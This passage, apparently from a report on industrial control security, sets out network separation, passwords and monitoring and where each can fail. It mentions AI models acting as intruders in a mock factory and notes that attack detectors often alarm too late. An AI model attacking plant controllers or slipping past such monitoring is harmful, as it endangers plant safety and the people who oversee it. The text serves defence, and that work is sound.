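| Measure | What it does whatever the attacker knows | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separated networks | Reduces the number of machines that can reach the controller | An intruder takes over one of the permitted machines |
| Access control | Makes a long, random password impractical to guess | Somebody steals the password, or the login itself has a flaw |
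| Monitoring | Gives staff a chance to notice the attack | The alarm comes too late, or nobody is watching |

The first and third of these measures suit industrial equipment because it is predictable. A controller usually exchanges messages with only a few known machines, so the owner can block all others and treat any new connection as suspicious. An attacker who knows everything about the controller still has to get through one of those machines. In Booz Allen's mock factory, separating the networks slowed the AI models but did not stop them. A password did stop the intruders at Monterrey.

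Monitoring is the least certain, because the alarm may come too late. Abbas and colleagues replayed their 392 failed recoveries with two advanced attack detectors. One raised the alarm early enough for recovery to work in 28% of cases, and the other in 20%. A plant that relies on monitoring therefore still needs a safe way to shut down or run by hand when the alarm is late.
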